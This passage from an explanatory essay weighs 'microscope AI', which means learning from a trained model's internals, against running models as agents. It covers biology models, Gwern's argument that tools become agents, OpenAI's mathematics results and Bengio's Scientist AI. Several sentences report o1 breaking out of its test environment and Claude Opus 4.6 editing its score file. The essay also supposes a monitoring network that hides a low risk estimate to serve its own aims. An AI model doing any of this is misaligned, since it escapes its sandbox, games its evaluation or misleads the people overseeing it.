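Kendiukhov describes the first stage as a direct export from the frozen model's weights, with no training. But the discovery that preceded it required forward passes, because it used averages of scGPT's representations of many cells. The adaptor and the readouts also needed cell data, but they did not require further training of scGPT.

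Even the export may not have used the weights alone. Kendiukhov calls the matrices value-projection weights, but each is 1,200 by 1,200, while scGPT's summary of a cell has only 512 numbers. Matrices of that size could come from multiplying the weights by the model's stored gene vectors. They could also be attention scores between genes, which exist only when the model runs. The paper's equations don't show which method was used.

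Once extracted, the algorithm can run without scGPT. Preparing it took about 100 seconds, compared with 86 minutes to run all the cells through the model. One of the 96 attention heads, in an early layer, was enough to keep the algorithm's performance at classifying cells, and it took up only 5.9 megabytes.

### How it compares with other methods

Kendiukhov compared the algorithm with standard methods on cells that had played no part in training the adaptor. They came from the same atlas of human tissues as the training cells, so some of the donors may have been the same. One task was to put cells in order of maturity. Biologists call such an ordering pseudotime, and its score here is a rank correlation with the chart, where 1 would be a perfect order and 0 no relation. (The score ignores whether the order runs forwards or backwards.)

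| Task | Extracted algorithm | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Order cells by maturity (rank correlation) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
| Tell CD4 from CD8 T cells (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Tell monocytes from macrophages (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (diffusion pseudotime) |
| Identify the main branch (balanced accuracy) | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw gene activity) |
| Identify the exact stage (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw gene activity) |

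The adaptor's clear win over Palantir and diffusion pseudotime was in ordering the cells, but the comparison favored the adaptor. It had been trained on distances on a developmental chart, and the test scored its ordering against depth on the same kind of chart. The other two methods work from the cells' gene activity and never learn those distances. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 88 test splits reused the same 15 donors.

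On the other tasks, the algorithm does about as well as simpler methods, with a modest lead in separating the T cells. Small networks that Kendiukhov trained directly on raw gene activity were better at identifying stages but worse at separating the T cells, which suggests that scGPT's matrices contribute something. The table doesn't include a stricter test, which would train the same adaptor on raw gene activity, or on random matrices of the same size, to see how much of the advantage disappeared.

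The map transferred well to this large set of additional atlas cells and to a separate set from several donors, but failed on a small set from the lung. Kendiukhov also applied the method to communication between cells. The first version did worse on outside data than a basic two-dimensional statistical summary, and the final version beat that summary by only 0.006.

To find out what the algorithm had learned, Kendiukhov broke a compressed version of it into 64 factors and removed them one at a time. Four factors accounted for about two thirds of the total damage. Their strongest genes belonged to familiar groups, such as those that distinguish B cells from T cells. But keeping only those four factors reduced accuracy on the main branches from 0.820 to 0.572.

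The extraction produced a new tool but no new facts about blood. The developmental chart came from biologists, and the parts that Kendiukhov could interpret matched what they already knew.

### Genes that are active together

A map of how cells resemble each other shows little about what makes one kind of cell turn into another. Suppose gene C switches on genes A and B. A and B will then be active in the same cells, and a model can predict one from the other, although neither affects the other. A drug that silenced A would leave B unchanged. Biologists call this shared activity co-expression, but a treatment usually has to rely on regulation, the causal link from C to A and B.

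Earlier studies of scGPT and Geneformer, a similar model, found mostly co-expression, meaning which genes are active together. Kendiukhov, who carried out several of these studies, reports that the attention between genes reflected co-expression, and that simple measurements of individual genes predicted the effect of disturbing a gene better than attention did. Sparse autoencoders found more than 107,000 features in the two models, many of which matched known biological pathways. But only 6.2 per cent of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, produced a response specific to the genes they control.

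The low percentage could be due to the tool, since the first linear probes of Othello-GPT also missed something that was there. But Posner and colleagues cite a study that makes this less likely. It found that models of this kind predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did. That test uses only a model's predictions, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the model's internals. If scGPT contained a good account of regulation that its predictions could use, it should have done better.

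These results are compatible with the blood-cell map. Cells at neighbouring stages have similar gene activity, so a model can place them near each other using co-expression alone. When Kendiukhov moved points on the map from stem cells towards one of the mature branches, they increasingly resembled that branch. This shows that the map is well ordered, but not that a treatment could push a real cell in that direction.

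The training data may explain much of this. Measurements of undisturbed cells rarely show which gene is acting on which, so training on them does little to make a model learn these relationships. Training on experiments in which biologists switched genes off might do more.

### Known concepts in proteins and genomes

Researchers have had more consistent success with models of proteins. ESM-2 is a language model trained on protein sequences, which are chains of amino acids written as letters. Posner and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on its activations found features for binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and for common structural motifs. Biologists had described both long before, but no one had labelled them for the model.

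That is good evidence that the method works, just as recovering an Othello board is, but it is much weaker evidence that the method finds new things. One reason is that people usually identify a feature by comparing the places where it is active with entries in a database, and name it if the two match. A feature for something biologists have never described would match nothing, so it would look much like a meaningless feature.

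Features that match concepts people already have could still lead to small discoveries, such as a new fact about one protein. If a feature that reliably marks a certain kind of binding site is also active on a protein whose database entry lists no such site, the entry may be incomplete. A biologist could check this in the laboratory.

Work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, produced similar results. Its developers reported features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. Goodfire also found that Evo 2 arranges species in a way that matches the evolutionary tree, and Kendiukhov set out to follow this example with blood cells.

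Goodfire's team recognised the tree of life in a model trained on raw sequences by comparing it with an existing tree. It is impressive that the model represents this tree, but biologists have been building such trees for decades by comparing DNA directly. A disagreement between the model's tree and the accepted one would be more interesting than a match. It might reveal a mistake in the accepted tree, or only that the model had grouped two species for some reason other than ancestry, and biologists would need other evidence to tell which.

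### Faces and jail decisions

In an earlier study outside biology, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan went further in testing whether their finding was new. They trained a network to predict from a mugshot whether a judge would jail the defendant until trial. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used another network to alter faces gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They then showed people pairs of altered faces and asked them to describe the difference. Two descriptions stood out, that some defendants looked better groomed and that some had heavier faces. Other people rated the original photographs for these qualities, and the ratings helped predict the judges' real decisions. Defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced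 were less likely to go to jail. Race and other demographic differences didn't explain the pattern, and neither did the facial traits that psychologists had already studied.

Ludwig and Mullainathan worked mainly from the network's predictions and how they changed with the image, and didn't look for features in its activations, so their result is only distantly related to microscope AI. But unlike the biological cases, it includes a new hypothesis in plain words that others could check without the network. A correlation between grooming and jail doesn't prove that grooming sways judges, since well-groomed defendants may differ in other ways that a judge can see in court.

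| Case | Was the finding new? | Did it come from the model's internals? | Did anyone test it outside the model? | Would ordinary analysis have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiades: fragment length and Alzheimer's | Probably, for this disease | Partly; the link to the disease came from a classifier trained on 81 people | Yes, on 25 people; no independent replication | Very likely, if someone had tried fragment length |
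| scGPT: blood-cell development | The algorithm was; the biology wasn't | Partly; the adaptor learned from a known chart | Yes, on cells not used in training; not in laboratory experiments | The chart already existed; other methods match most of the results |
| ESM-2: binding sites and motifs | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, against existing knowledge | Biologists had already described them |
| Evo 2: gene features and the tree of life | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, against existing knowledge | Biologists already knew them from other methods |
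| Mugshots: grooming and heavy faces | Yes | Only indirectly, through changes in the predictions | Yes, with separate ratings and real decisions | Only if someone had thought to rate those qualities |

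## Whether inspection can compete with running the model

In the biological cases, inspection competed with ordinary statistics. Microscope AI as a whole has a stronger competitor, which is running the model and using its output. Olah expected microscopes to be outcompeted. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that he mostly agreed with an essay by the writer Gwern on why agents will beat tools, and that he therefore bet mainly on other uses of interpretability.

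### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky described a tool as software that works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows people the result, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can leave out that last step if they can separate it from the rest.

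Gwern's economic objection is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, and a machine makes the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When a human reviewer causes half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, h is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine can only double the firm's speed. A faster machine helps less with a microscope, because people have to extract the knowledge as well as make the decision. If people account for 90 per cent of the time, a faster machine can increase speed by at most 11 per cent.

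People may also stop being useful for checking a model's work. In "advanced chess", where players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their data, their computations and their actions. Suppose a program has to find the dose of a drug, between 0 and 1 gram, at which cells in a dish start to die. If it can choose each dose, it can halve the remaining range with every test and locate the threshold to within a milligram in ten tests. With doses picked at random, it would need about a thousand. A program that can choose its computations can spend longer on hard cases and waste less effort on easy ones. Gwern's example for actions is AlphaGo, a Go program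 that first learned to predict human moves and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained. An agent can also choose not to act, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

This part of the argument depends on a very broad idea of action. Gwern counts attention as an action because it lets a network concentrate on the relevant part of its input, but every transformer trained purely to predict has attention, so a microscope can have it too. A chemist who knows how to halve a range can choose the ten doses and add the results to the training data. A microscope can't easily match the speed of an agent that runs its own experiments, or the agent's access to data that exist only after somebody has learned to act well, as in Go.

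*Tools want to become agents* adds that if people ask a planning tool how best to use their resources, the tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A predictive model that nobody asks for plans won't produce that plan, but its owners might still think of letting it act.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that companies have commercial reasons to build agents because customers want them. It also argues that training systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not developers want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. During an audit in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 likewise found a way to succeed that its developers didn't intend, by editing the file containing its score. Incidents like these are a reason to want an alternative to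 agents, even if it is slower.

### Two ways to be uncompetitive

Hubinger defines training competitiveness as whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system without losing that lead. He defines performance competitiveness as whether the finished system could do what people wanted advanced AI to do.

For a microscope, the first question covers both training the predictor and extracting what it has learned. In 2020 Hubinger thought that GPT-2's success made training look affordable, but he left open how much extraction would cost. Extraction still seems harder to pay for. Computers can build a dictionary of features for a large model, but someone then has to recognise which of them are new and true. *Is model interpretability a code smell?*, written for people in biotechnology, suggests that when they want to interpret a model, it is often because its output lacks the information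 they need. If they then add an interpretability tool, they may only come to believe that they have that information.

Hubinger considers performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI. It fails at fine motor control, since nobody can read a network fast enough to guide a robot's hand. It also fails where there are too many small decisions to pay people to make. A bank approving a million card payments a day would need more than 2,000 employees working eight-hour shifts, even if each decision took only a minute. In some of these cases, people could use what they learned from the microscope to write a simpler program that makes the decisions.

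Microscopes are best suited to a small number of important decisions, such as whether a government should build a vaccine factory. For these, the cost of a few experts is trivial, and people may pay extra to have a human in charge because they find it easier to negotiate with one. Hubinger's examples were automating chief executives and doing AI research. AI research now looks less suitable, because much research consists of trying many ideas, most of which fail. Results in mathematics show how well a running model can do this.

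### Four thousand mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and claims results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

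About 42 per cent of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so most of the claims remain unverified. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

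Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A case from September shows why such checks matter. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

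Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result in the October release, not counting failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result would be about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still little compared with months of a mathematician's salary. OpenAI published the number of attempts for this release. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI announced ten results that summer, it did not say how many problems it had paid to work on without solving them.

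Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents in parallel for about 88 hours, or about a century of work by one agent. By contrast, nearly all the October results came from a single agent given one instruction, although some needed several attempts.

Inspection has produced nothing comparable. Its results include a possible marker for Alzheimer's that researchers tested on 25 people, and small gains by four grandmasters who learned mostly from the program's moves. Even if we counted only the 156 or so results with Lean proofs, and half of those answered the wrong question, running models would still be far ahead. The comparison is unfair to inspection, because a computer can check a proof and companies have spent much more on agents than anyone has on microscopes. But Gwern's argument also predicts that difference in spending.

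### Proofs that few people understand

The mathematicians' complaints suggest that a microscope might add human understanding. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that experts believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript was technically correct but could learn little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

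An answer can be useful before anyone understands it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that the number theorist Dongryul Kim simplified his own work using OpenAI's claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim doubted that anyone yet understood the proof, which had not passed review. The article also mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and a report that researchers had verified it, but doesn't describe the check. OpenAI's claim about the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics, is even harder to assess because in October the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it.

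Microscope AI is meant to provide reasons as well as answers, but when a running model writes a proof badly, mathematicians have easier ways to understand it than studying the network's activations. They can study the proof itself, or ask the model to explain or rewrite a step. The explanation may not match how the model found the proof, but that hardly matters if the explanation is valid.

Inspection would have a clearer advantage on questions where nobody can check the answer and a persuasive answer could do harm, such as how to prevent a recession. A reader who finds a possible cause inside a network can at least test it separately. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that interpreting a trained model can produce scientific knowledge without a complete understanding of the model's mechanism, provided that empirical tests limit what people conclude. That supports using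 microscope AI in science, but the same tests would also work on a hypothesis that the model had written out.

### Predictors that people do question

Two other proposals try to avoid agents while still using a model's outputs. Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by averaging over those theories:

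P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio and colleagues want to use it for research and as a guardrail. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies that an action carries a 0.1 per cent risk, while another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 40 per cent risk. The weighted average is about 4.1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, even though the risk under the more probable theory is below the limit.

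Checking every step an agent takes requires frequent small decisions, which a microscope can't make. A model that is run to estimate the risk of each step can make them, but people then have to trust its estimates. Calculating the risk exactly would mean summing over far too many possible theories, so a network has to approximate the sum, and an optimiser hidden in that network could report a low risk when that suited its aims. Under microscope AI, a false estimate inside the network would mislead only people who read it and didn't test it.

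In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues set out an approach called conditioning predictive models, which uses something closer to an ordinary language model. Developers describe an imagined observation, such as the title page of a future paper by careful safety researchers, and the model predicts the rest, which should resemble what those researchers would write.

The danger is that the model also has to guess who wrote the paper. Suppose that it gives a 5 per cent chance to a future in which an untrustworthy AI writes such papers. Suppose also that the title page promises a brilliant solution, which such an AI would produce one time in ten and people one time in a thousand. The probability that the AI is the author is then

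0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.84

The model would probably imitate that AI, even though it had no aims of its own. Asking for a less impressive paper makes a human author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers to describe situations in which people clearly wrote the text and not to ask for much more than people could achieve.

Having the model predict what a human author would write is much more convenient than inspecting it with a microscope, because it needs no tool for finding knowledge inside the network and the result is in ordinary language. But it can't teach readers things that no plausible human author would know. It also exposes them to text that the model predicts someone might have written to persuade them, and to forecasts that can be self-fulfilling.

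### Segerie's case against microscopes

Some interpretability researchers cite microscope AI as a reason for their work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, thinks it is a poor reason. Segerie's definition of microscope AI allows researchers to run the model, but only halfway through, so it falls between the loose and strict meanings of "without running it".

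One of Segerie's objections was that inspection had taught people almost nothing new. McGrath and colleagues had looked inside AlphaZero only for concepts that chess players already knew, and Go players learn from a program's moves, not from its weights. Segerie also doubted that anyone could learn category theory by reverse engineering the mathematician Terence Tao's brain. The grandmaster study, which came out later that year, answers this only partly at best, because its players studied moves too.

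The more original objection divides the facts that a microscope might reveal into three kinds:

- If a fact is already written down somewhere, people can look it up.
- If nobody knows it, someone has to discover it by experimenting or by thinking actively, which takes an agent.
- If it is hidden in the training data, a system that found it by gradient descent alone, without exploring, would probably have to be so capable that it was already dangerous.

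The third claim is the weakest, and it covers the cases microscope AI is mainly for. A small network found an unexpected way to add numbers modulo 113 and was not dangerous. Measurements of cells and DNA may contain unnoticed patterns, and a narrow model can learn them without being able to do much else. Segerie's claim is more plausible for deep ideas in mathematics or for a general model of the world. Segerie was "quite uncertain" about the reasoning.

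Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance, gave the main reply to the post as a whole. He argued that breakthroughs open up uses nobody could have described beforehand, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie answered that one can only judge a line of research by its particular difficulties. That seems right for choosing between microscope AI and alternatives, since an appeal to unforeseen benefits would support almost any basic research. Ngo's argument is better as a defence of interpretability in general, which could prove worthwhile even if microscope AI never works.

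Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering activations, but still saw large problems with the autoencoders and stood by the post's view of priorities. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes had disappointing results, which makes the autoencoders a less convincing reason for hope.

### Whether understanding speeds up AI

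Better tools for reading networks may also help people build stronger networks. Segerie points out that research on induction heads contributed to better network designs, and that a method much like the logit lens helps models produce their outputs faster. Segerie thinks a complete translation of GPT-4 into readable code would be far more dangerous, because people or programs could then improve it piece by piece. A commenter on the post worried that developers would use such a translation to make a more efficient version of the same AI, then use what they saved to make a bigger one.

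*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress, but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. He saw the main question as whether engineers who understand their networks can design better ones than an automated search can. If they can, interpretability speeds up AI but also moves the field towards systems that people understand. Otherwise it does neither, but it remains useful for audits.

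Segerie's examples don't fit this reply very well. A trick that makes a model faster helps its developers immediately, whether or not they start designing more deliberately. The effect of microscope AI depends largely on the subject the model was trained on. A model of blood cells would reveal little about how to build AI, but one trained on records of AI experiments might reveal a lot, and anyone could use those findings to build agents.

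### A lead or a slowdown

Olah suggested that developers might stick with microscopes for quite some time if they had very good interpretability tools and the largest group of AI developers had a strong lead over the next. That group could spend the time working out how to make agents safe.

The lead a group needs depends on how much slower microscopes are than agents. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading group could reach an important result in 10 months with agents. A rival that is 12 months behind and uses agents would reach it in month 22. If microscopes take twice as long as agents, the leader finishes in month 20 and stays ahead. If they take three times as long, it finishes in month 30, eight months after its rival. Extraction is so slow today that no realistic lead would be enough, except on narrow questions.

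Olah also hoped researchers would come to value understanding over benchmark scores. He helped found *Distill*, a journal that gave researchers academic credit for explaining networks, and wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who are used to tracing circuits in living things. *Distill* went on hiatus in 2021. Interpretability has grown since then, but it has not led companies to stop building agents.

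An agreed slowdown would reduce the need for a lead, because the rival would be waiting too. It would also suit microscopes, since researchers could study existing predictive models without training stronger ones. But an agreement that allowed microscopes and banned agents would be hard to enforce, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run it for answers immediately and can train it further to act. Inspecting the model file would not be enough, so the agreement would have to control what people do with their computers.

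Even without a lead or an agreement, people could still use microscope AI where reasons matter more than speed. A hospital that has to justify a new treatment will run trials for years anyway, so spending a few months studying a network would add little delay.
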